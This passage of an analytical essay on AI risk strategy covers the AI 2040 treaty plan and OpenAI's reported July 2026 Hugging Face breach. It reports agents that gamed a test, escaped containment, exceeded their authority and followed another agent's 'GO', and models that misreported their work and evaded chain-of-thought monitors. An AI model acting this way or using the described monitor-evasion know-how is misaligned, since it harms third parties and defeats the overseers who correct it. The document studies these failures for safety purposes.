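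They set a low standard for alignment, requiring only that an AI have no reason to destroy humanity. An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics might meet that standard. They doubt that this outcome would last, because companies want AI that does useful work. If a company's AI lost interest in people and left for space, the company would build another that it could exploit.

Oversight also has to last, and small risks accumulate over thousands of years. If the risk of destruction is 0.1% per year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. Better AI may also improve safety tools, but Cappelen and colleagues expect new abilities to advance faster than those tools from time to time, and one such period could be enough to cause that destruction. A developer trying to get safely through the next few years does not need oversight that lasts this long, although somebody eventually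 would.

Incremental work might even make a ban less likely. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest that some safety researchers should prepare to use accidents to bring about bans. But they do not conclude that people should let any given accident happen, because preventing it avoids the direct harm and may hardly change the chance of a ban.

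On the alignment fan's figures, raising the chance of successful oversight from 40% to 50% lowers the risk from 21.6% to 18%. If the same tools also prevented accidents that would have led to a ban, the chance of a ban would have to fall from 20% to 4% to cancel that gain. That is a large drop for better monitoring to cause, so the warning seems to be more a reason to publicise near misses than to neglect oversight.

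### Which side has to satisfy the list

Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five 80% probabilities together to estimate the chance of doom, and Harms did the same to estimate the chance of a rescue. If five independent conditions each have an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 33%. The chance of doom is therefore 33% if doom requires all five conditions, but 67% if survival requires them.

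Logic alone does not favour either list. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* pointed out that denying that several things are all true is the same as saying that at least one is false. So if doom needs five things, survival needs only one of them to fail. With consistent probabilities, both descriptions give the same answer. But people tend to give a comfortable figure such as 80% to each item on whichever list they see, so the choice of list strongly affects their estimate.

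Listing conditions for doom makes sense if the failure of any one of them would save humanity. Never building superintelligence would nearly meet this test, though Cappelen and colleagues warn that millions of AIs with human-level ability could also be dangerous if they controlled large parts of the economy and the weapons. Better alignment methods meet it only if every developer that matters uses them. If there are five such developers and they act independently, each needs a 93% chance of using them for the chance that all five do so to reach the 70% assigned to this stage.

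Listing conditions for survival makes sense if any single failure would be fatal and nobody could repair it. That would be true if one rogue AI could defeat many aligned ones, or if several safety measures all had to work on the first critical try. Such a list is too pessimistic if something else would catch the failure. Multiplying the probabilities that Karnofsky's three objections are false treats them as such a list, because it assumes that survival requires all three to be false.

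The real situation is probably a mixture, with several ways to survive that each need several things to go right. If there are three independent ways, and each needs three things that each have an 80% chance of going right, then each way has a 51% chance of working and there is an 88% chance that at least one does. Someone who treated all nine things as necessary for survival would put the chance of survival at 13%.

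The two lists also imply different priorities for safety work. If survival requires every condition on the list to hold, an extra percentage point helps most at the weakest condition, and perfecting one of the five raises the chance of survival only from 33% to 41%. If doom requires every barrier to fail, one perfect barrier eliminates the risk, and an extra point helps most at the strongest barrier. On Bentham's Bulldog's figures, adding ten points to the chance of success at either alignment stage lowers the risk from 2.6% to 1.7%, while adding ten points to the chance that superintelligence cannot win lowers it only to 2.3%.

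## AI 2040: Plan A and the choice between a treaty and incremental work

Cappelen and colleagues list banning dangerous research and aligning AI as separate ways to survive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since proposed a treaty that would slow research, largely to give people time to solve alignment. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and describes a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The six authors include Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team also produced *AI 2027*. They recommend the deal, which they call Plan A, but don't predict that it will happen.

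### How the deal would work

In the scenario, an American president proposes the deal in 2029, shortly before AI can do AI research without people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, argues that China could plausibly accept because its government also worries about social disruption and dangerous AI, and because China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie.

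Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. It relies on tracking chips, because only a few factories make the ones that train advanced AI, and large data centres are hard to hide. Owners declare the chips they have, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. During the first year, companies stop training new models but keep running existing ones. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's summary of the scenario and its supplements, by the end of that year each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

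Training then resumes under four rules. Progress must be slow enough for people to be confident that it is safe. Companies publish nearly all their research, including how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private. Firms in many countries are allowed to catch up with the leaders. If the deal collapses, the countries can destroy the computing power they have added since signing it. Without this last rule, a renewed race would be even faster than the original, because the world might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power. China therefore builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could disable them without starting a world war.

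In Plan A, AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and companies stop there to work on alignment. Alexander gives several reasons why they can't wait fifty years. Arms agreements tend to break down. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project using hidden chips could become dangerous after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms might also eventually let a university train dangerous AI, and inspectors could hardly watch every university computer.

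### What the extra decade is for

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo from July 2026, gives the alignment strategy in this order:

1. Developers build strong controls for AI that may be misaligned. Independently trained AIs watch one another, and teams of attackers keep looking for ways past the controls.
2. Using interpretability, better data and redesigned training, developers make AI that matches top human experts and is honest and cooperative, though nobody can yet guarantee this in every situation.
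3. Vast numbers of these AIs do alignment research.
4. They develop systems that people can understand much better, or can even prove safe.

Alexander adds that the data centres' connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. He expects such controls to contain AI as capable as human experts but not superintelligence, so the companies pause in 2035.

Plan A differs from earlier proposals far more in its politics than in its technical work. Karnofsky and Shlegeris also wanted to use AI that people could not fully trust for safety research, and most of Plan A's techniques for controlling and training the expert AIs are incremental.

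Kokotajlo thinks a few months would probably not be enough for that work. He expects developers to halt several times on the way to superintelligence and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Safe methods may also take longer. He told 80,000 Hours that even a decade would probably be too short if humans did all the research. But a billion trustworthy AIs working at 100 times human speed would do 100 billion person-years of research every year, and he thinks they could plausibly solve the problem in a few years.

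Much then depends on whether the expert AIs are honest, because guards and slow connections don't help people distinguish a sound safety argument from a subtly wrong one. Alexander wants early research to focus on producing AIs that don't fake their alignment work. People would still have to know when they had succeeded, a difficulty that Wei Dai and Vaniver raised about earlier plans.

If alignment remains unsolved, the deal allows the pause to continue indefinitely. If people become very sure they have solved it, perhaps around 2040, they give AI the final say over things like nuclear weapons but keep making ordinary policy themselves. A careful move to superintelligence follows.

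### Plans B, C, D and S

The scenario also describes what the United States might do in 2029 instead. Eli Lifland, another author, compares the options in a supplement. The table shows his estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover, as Hamamoto reports them, and the last column gives the range across five of the authors.

| Plan | What happens | Time from AI that automates coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
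|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries agree on a verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI projects and spends the time gained on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
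| S | Governments halt the development of more capable AI, for at least a few years | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

These letters differ from the ones Greenblatt used in 2025. In his Plan B, the US government secured one to three years for safety work, and his Plan D was about a small team inside a reluctant company. The AI Futures Project has also changed its own letters. Marsh's earlier guest post on its blog, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, used "burn the lead" as another name for Plan B, but *AI 2040* uses it for Plan C. An estimate for "Plan B" is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which document it comes from.

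Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. He estimates that Plan A allows about a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 under Plan D. By his estimates, the odds of avoiding takeover are about 7.7 times as high under Plan A as under Plan D. If the extra research explained the whole difference, each doubling of research would raise the odds by only about 18%. The return on research could be even lower, because the plans also differ in other ways, such as how carefully companies use the results.

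### How the authors' numbers fit together

According to 80,000 Hours, AI 2040 gives "Plan A (or something like it)" a 5–20% chance of happening, slightly higher than the 3–15% in the supplement. The looser wording may explain the difference, or the authors may have revised their figures, since they have kept updating the site. Hamamoto's summary has also corrected several of its earlier figures, so small discrepancies don't mean much. On either range, the authors think the plan they recommend will probably not happen. All five authors who gave estimates consider Plan D the most likely.

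Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A. He compares it to "playing Russian roulette with everyone" (one bullet in six chambers gives about 17%). The supplement gives a 70–81% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A, which implies a higher risk of 19–30%. Kokotajlo's figure may be lower because he excludes takeovers in which some people survive and live tolerably.

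He told 80,000 Hours that loss of control is more likely than not under present race conditions. In the supplement, he puts the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D at 10%, while Greenblatt puts it at 55%. Greenblatt's figure implies a 45% risk of takeover, the same as his 2025 estimate for his own Plan D, which he defined differently.

The authors' most informative disagreement is about Plan C, where a company uses its lead to slow down by a few months. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the lead author, put the risk of AI takeover under Plan C at roughly 70%, while Greenblatt puts it at about 20%. Replacing Plan C with a treaty could therefore lower the risk by up to about 70 percentage points on their estimate, but by no more than about 20 on his. Greenblatt can still prefer the treaty because he expects a race to be more likely than Plan C, and because a treaty might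 prevent other disasters. The authors also worry about war and about a company head or president using obedient AI to become a dictator. Partly because of these risks, Lifland gives Plan A only a 42% chance of leading to a great future, compared with a 72% chance of avoiding AI takeover.

### Comparing a better chance of a treaty with safer AI

Some round, purely illustrative figures show how work on the treaty compares with incremental safety work. Suppose the deal has a 10% chance of happening, and the risk of takeover is 15% with the deal and 60% without it. The 60% is within the range of 50–75% that Lifland's figures imply for Plans B to D. The overall chance of success is then

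0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.445, or 44.5%.

The risk is 60% without the deal and 15% with it, so raising the chance of the deal by one percentage point adds 0.45 points to the chance of success. Incremental work that cuts the no-deal risk by half a point, from 60% to 59.5%, adds just as much, because there is a 90% chance of no deal.

In general, if *p* is the chance of the deal, *a* the risk with it and *n* the risk without it, raising *p* by one percentage point reduces overall risk as much as cutting *n* by (*n* − *a*)/(1 − *p*) percentage points. The table keeps *p* at 10%.

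| Risk without the deal | Risk with the deal | Overall chance of success | Gain from one more point of chance for the deal | Cut in no-deal risk worth as much | Increase in the no-deal odds of success that this cut requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 85% | None | None | None |
| 60% | 15% | 44.5% | 0.45 points | 0.5 points | 2% |
| 98% | 15% | 10.3% | 0.83 points | 0.92 points | 47% |
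| 98% | 90% | 2.8% | 0.08 points | 0.09 points | 5% |

Someone who thinks the risk is 15% with or without the deal has no reason to want the treaty as protection against takeover, and should put all their effort into safer AI. If the risk without a deal is 98%, the treaty lowers it nearly twice as much as it would from 60%, provided that it still brings the risk down to 15%. Many people who are that pessimistic would doubt that it could. If they think even ten careful years leave a 90% risk, raising the chance of a deal by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by less than a tenth of a point.

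The last column matters because small cuts in risk are much harder to make at the bottom of the logistic success curve. Cutting the risk from 60% to 59.5% requires raising the odds of success by 2%, while cutting it from 98% to about 97.1% requires raising them by 47%. Raising the chance of the treaty from 10% to 11% increases its odds by 11%. So if equal percentage increases in odds took equal effort, incremental work would be the better choice for someone who puts the risk at 60%, and the treaty for someone who expects it to lower the risk from 98% to 15%. Nobody knows whether they do. For example, an agreement between two governments might be impossible for years and then become possible in a week, after a frightening incident.

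Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's estimates imply quite different values for the treaty. Kokotajlo puts the risk under Plan D at 90%, while Greenblatt puts it at 45%. If the risk with a treaty is 15% and the alternative is Plan D, each percentage point added to the chance of a treaty lowers the overall risk by 0.75 points on Kokotajlo's estimate and 0.3 points on Greenblatt's. They can therefore endorse the same document and still have good reason to spend their time differently.

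### Whether a slowdown would be enough

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi collected responses from readers of the scenario. Nate Soares called the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted that the plan would work as written. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should push on to superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people are unlikely to listen. But the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks "has a shot".

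He objects mainly to the incremental part of Plan A. The treaty gives people more time, but he doubts they would use it to find out what they need to know.

The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a shutdown (Plan S). In the LessWrong discussion of the project's announcement, a co-author of the scenario wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The project recommends Plan A because it expects a shutdown to collapse within a decade or so, after which the race would resume with less safety research done. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 28% chance of lasting twenty-five. At 1% a year, the figures are 90% and 78%. Someone who expects agreements to last and thinks alignment needs several decades therefore has a strong reason to prefer the shutdown.

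The same doubt weakens Plan A's safeguard, the permission to pause indefinitely, which is useful only if governments keep the agreement going. The switch to a shutdown that Soares hopes for also requires a lasting agreement. One possible reply is that ten years of shared research and inspections might leave governments better able to agree on a longer halt than they are now.

Others in the discussion suggested ways to prolong a delay or make use of it. One wanted to restrict the supply of chips instead of focusing on algorithms, and thought this alone could often provide 15 to 30 years. Another wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent, arguing that humanity might be as far from understanding alignment as the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. An author replied that raising the whole world's intelligence as much as the commenter hoped would take at least 40 years,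 and that smarter people might also build superintelligence faster.

A third commenter put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if AI companies continue roughly as they have so far. The commenter objected to Plan A's openness because someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading such discoveries. An author worried that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. Plan A tries to reduce the danger by getting most progress from more computing power rather than better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can withdraw a published algorithm. This approach would still fail if a small group discovered such an efficient algorithm.

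### Optimism, politics and the premise

Richard Ngo, who helped to improve the scenario before its release, criticised its framing in "Selective Optimism". According to thezvi's summary, Ngo argues that readers can't easily tell which events the scenario recommends and which it includes for realism. This problem comes from the scenario's design, in which, Alexander explains, America makes only good decisions while other countries behave believably and try to thwart it when that is in their interest. Such a story can show what would have to go right, but not how likely an American government is to do its part. Ngo and the scenario's authors would also like a slower handoff to AI.

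Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction to Plan A was that too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem was, and that the plan was the best available. Both views can be right, since the best available plan can still have a low chance of success. How low that chance is depends on whether every step is necessary, which Harms and Bentham's Bulldog disagreed about.

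Several objections are political. Some readers think America or China would never agree. Kyle Corbitt could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres in 2030, especially if they were put there because Canada was a soft target. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that politicians would connect AI with China at all, and thought an alarmed government would be more likely to take over the AI companies. These objections count more against the plan's details than against some kind of agreement, but they are still good reasons to doubt that the chance is near the top of the authors' range.

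Other critics think the plan is unnecessary, either because superintelligence is not coming soon or because companies will solve alignment as part of their normal work. The journalist Timothy B. Lee described an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people like him who don't. thezvi, who doesn't endorse Plan A but wants people to study it seriously, agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose it. If they are right about the risk, the deal would have large downsides and almost no benefit.

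The economic predictions also drew criticism. In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that any realistic scenario could include this. The inspections don't depend on such growth, but political support for a slower pace might, because Alexander relies on an enormous surplus to keep everyone satisfied with it. With ordinary growth, governments would have less to share out.

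### Partial versions

Greenblatt expects the full plan not to happen but thinks it would still help if implemented partially or less well. He considers verification and strong transparency its core, believes they would "go pretty far" by themselves, and thinks that a worse version could develop into a better one. If he is right, working towards the plan is more valuable than the low probability of the complete scenario suggests.

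Since publishing the scenario, its authors have moved towards starting with one country. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, they suggest that the United States could regulate its own companies first and seek an international deal later. This would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and sometimes steal American algorithms. The post offers four options:

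- a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable;
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers, perhaps 70%, and for published safety research, perhaps 25%;
- a rule that companies may use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier to help with AI research;
- a limit on each company's risk, which independent assessors would estimate.

These measures are incremental if they let companies go on developing AI. Even a short pause stops development, so it is not incremental. The rules on computing power and older models change how companies train and use AI without stopping them, so they are incremental in method, though they require more political will than a company's own reforms. A risk limit is incremental as long as companies can meet it by using safer methods; if they can't, it stops development. Plan A goes well beyond the incremental approach,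 since it begins by pausing all new training and pauses again for years in the 2030s.

The post gives an example in which racing at full speed carries a 75% risk of takeover, and regulation could reduce that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If there is also a 10% chance of an international deal that carries a 15% risk, the regulation raises the overall chance of avoiding takeover from 31% to 62.5%. Without regulation, the chance of a deal would have to rise from 10% to 62.5% to have the same effect. This is a strong argument for domestic rules if the 40% is close to correct, but the post offers that figure only as an illustration, and it depends on a government writing good rules and enforcing them.

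A 40% risk would still be extraordinarily high. The post converts it to an average limit of roughly 1% a month and notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that hourly risk, and it would apply to all of humanity.

There has been some political movement in this direction. In late July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on pacing in September. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that leading companies use around half their computing power for AI research and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race significantly. He also gave about a 50% chance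 that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. If that happens, a president who proposes Plan A in 2029 will be too late to prevent it. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require American companies to slow down today, with essentially no further preparation.

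## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and repairing failures as they appear

In July 2026, as an ordinary safety precaution, OpenAI was testing how well several AI models could attack software. The models worked as agents, choosing and carrying out their own steps on a computer. OpenAI had tried to keep them off the internet, but they reached it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". The company's response is the best real example so far of the incremental approach.

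No person directed the break-in. The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test, which had 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in notes they left for one another. The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it.

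Training may have encouraged this behaviour. During one earlier training run, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and some earned high scores that way. Karnofsky had described this danger in 2023.

Some agents read the notes, judged the activity unethical and left. Another hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, but went ahead after a fellow agent wrote "GO". Its training had given it some restraint, but not enough to ignore an instruction from an agent with no authority over it.

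### From the first signs to the restart

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the shared notes and agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who later dealt with the problem did not realise how much this mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which happened to delete the notes, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents were exchanging notes again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

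The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, the same day agents gained administrator access to part of its research systems. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

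OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also announced much wider monitoring, with automatic monitors required to watch every test and every reinforcement learning run in which a capable model used tools. After the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. The company restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra, which had played no part in the breach, on 3 September.

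On 20 September another research model got onto the internet during training and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the 30-minute rule applied, that was about five times the company's own limit. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

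On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Hours later it announced another pause in training and said it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). Three days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had escaped, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and exceeded its authority without checking with anyone.

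Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its repaired systems. The agents found ways to escape, reach the internet and communicate with agents they should not have been able to contact, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. It resumed training on 1 October, after a pause it counts as 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI was training its leading models without live internet access and was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

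The breach was the general kind of near miss that gave Bentham's Bulldog some of his optimism, but it led to pauses of days or weeks, not a shutdown. This hardly counts against his view, since he thought it might take a murder by an AI to prompt a ban. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### What the repairs covered

A repair is good evidence for the incremental approach if people noticed the failure before it did serious harm and the fix covers that kind of failure, not just the one instance. It is better evidence if they would have noticed the failure even with the AI trying to hide it.

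| Failure | Noticed before serious harm? | Did the fix cover the kind of failure? | Would OpenAI have noticed a concealed version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and internet access, May to early July | Yes, but staff did not grasp what it meant | No, the agents were back within days | Very unlikely, since staff misjudged the open version |
| Hugging Face breach, July | No | Partly, since another model escaped in September | Unlikely, because key monitors were not running |
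| Government websites, summer | Apparently not, though reported harm was slight | Unclear | Unlikely |
| Escape of 20 September | Yes, as far as anyone has reported | Probably, if training stays offline | Uncertain |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's deception and overreach | Yes, before release | Not yet | Only if it also misbehaved in tests |

Detection clearly improved between July and September. In July the agents spent days inside another company's systems before OpenAI noticed, while in September the alert came within minutes. But OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Even if most of these failures were minor, OpenAI missed or misjudged a large number of them at the time.

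OpenAI's neglect of known precautions was part of what went wrong in July. The company had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, but did not use them during these tests. It also left out safeguards that it gives its customers. In later tests, the normal ChatGPT set-up reduced the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. This fits Shlegeris's view that many useful measures already exist and the harder problem is getting companies to apply them.

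OpenAI says the monitoring it had by August would have caught the agents more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to recognise exactly this behaviour during its investigation, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch failures nobody has seen yet.

The company also tried to change what its models do when they get stuck. It began rewarding them for reporting that a task was broken or impossible, and for distrusting instructions from agents without authority. It then built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and gave models an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, took the opportunity in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

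This is a large improvement on the failure OpenAI was trying to fix. However, even zero failures in 300 independent tests would be compatible with a true failure rate of 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Mint reported that, on a different test, the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on software that other people rely on. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tests differed, but they suggest that the repair may have covered a narrower kind of misbehaviour than attacking systems without permission.

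GPT-6.1 Astra is also a reason for doubt. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and found that it had to weigh the model's persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Such persistence had been one of the main causes of the July breach. The conflict that OpenAI had worked on over the summer was therefore back in the next model, though this time the company caught it before release.

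### Why Kokotajlo expects repairs to fall behind

Luisa Rodriguez put the hopeful view to Kokotajlo in his 80,000 Hours interview. She said OpenAI would learn from the Hugging Face incident and make a repeat much less likely, and asked why developers couldn't keep fixing failures that way as they appeared.

Kokotajlo's first answer was that some failures become obvious only when it is too late. A very clever agent that has the wrong aims and understands its situation may conceal those aims until it no longer needs to. Developers can fix the failures they see, but he thinks they cannot simply test for a large class of catastrophic errors.

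The agents in the July breach concealed little. They wrote about being a "swarm" and about whether their actions were authorised, and investigators could read this afterwards. The breach is therefore poor evidence that today's AI hides its aims. It looks more like the visible and increasingly large failures that Barak had predicted. But people still overlooked these agents, and they would presumably have had even more trouble noticing agents that tried hard to hide.

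The breach is at most a partial counterexample to Kokotajlo's expectation that no AI would be caught only after scheming against its developer and seizing a data centre. The July agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems before anyone stopped them, but they were trying to pass a test and had no evident plan against the company.

Kokotajlo's second reason was that changes accumulate, because the route to superintelligence may include several new kinds of AI, each with many training runs and adjustments. On 1 September OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date. Four weeks later it shelved the successor because it did worse at being honest and at staying within its authority. One such setback is manageable, but it shows that a repair made to one model may not carry over to the next.

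He also argued that safety takes time. Building a safe car requires spending money on seat belts and airbags, and an aligned AI may likewise need more money, more computing power or longer training. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed.

So far the delays have been tolerable. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the work it monitors, so with a fixed number of chips, ten weeks of that work would take twelve. The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a third of the time between 21 July and 1 October, although much other research continued. A company can accept such delays if its rivals do not overtake it in the meantime, but not all of them were pausing in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models as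 long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

None of Kokotajlo's reasons shows that repairs must fail. He thinks people would probably solve alignment if they carried out his treaty proposal really well, but overall he expects that they won't solve it in time.

### AI that repairs other AI

Repairs would keep up with new failures more easily if AI did most of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI could make such repairs on ten known failures, including deception, power seeking, flattering users and gaming the goal of a task. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce each failure in a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

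Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour and saw how it scored on three to five sets of test questions. They could read one another's results before trying again. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

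share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that improved from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined results from several sets of questions using the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three sets, its combined score would be 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that brought no improvement on one set scored zero overall.

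The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For deception, the agents averaged 85% across several runs, while proposals by six human safety researchers averaged 20%. A "mitigated" problem may therefore be nearly solved, as measured by these tests, or still have about three-quarters of the gap remaining.

Each failure also had a set of questions that the agents did not know existed. The leading method beat the untrained model on this hidden set for all ten failures. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations. This is fairly good evidence that the repairs addressed the general kind of failure, not just particular questions. When agents had only one set of questions to improve on, their method did not carry over, so the variety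 of tests mattered.

The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people made proposals, but the conditions favored the agents. The 28 human researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison.

The repairs may also have made the models less useful. The study rejected a method only if it clearly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions, and its tests had so few questions that a drop of about 11 points could go undetected. The repairs for all ten failures made instruction-following worse, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A company might hesitate to use such a repair.

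In a separate experiment closer to the conditions of a handoff, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This resembles one link in Clymer's chain of AIs, each aligning a slightly stronger successor, except that people had already built the tests Sonnet 5 used to check whether it was succeeding.

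Chen and colleagues conclude that automated repair of this kind could soon become practical, and Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals". Before the breach, Joe Carlsmith gave a broader reason for hope in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, where he argues that AI could do a huge amount of experimental work on alignment, including on detecting and preventing scheming. He adds that the AIs doing this research might themselves be scheming, which complicates the plan.

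A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these attempts, the agent trained the same model again to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reported. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but says that future models may not.

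The study did not test whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that may have encouraged OpenAI's agents to cheat. It also could not cover failures too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them. Chen and colleagues worry that some failures will appear only after days of independent work, so alignment would improve more slowly than capabilities, which get faster feedback. Their list also did not include misbehaviour that spreads between agents, as it did in July. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes another study in which teams of agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

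### Monitors and concealed failures

Both companies rely heavily on AI writing down its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It could escape detection when OpenAI had it deliberately do badly on tests, and it sometimes got past the monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

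These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, so they show its ability to do so rather than its tendency. The company found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text. But GPT-6 Astra is better at evading monitors than its predecessor, and concealing a failure depends on that ability.

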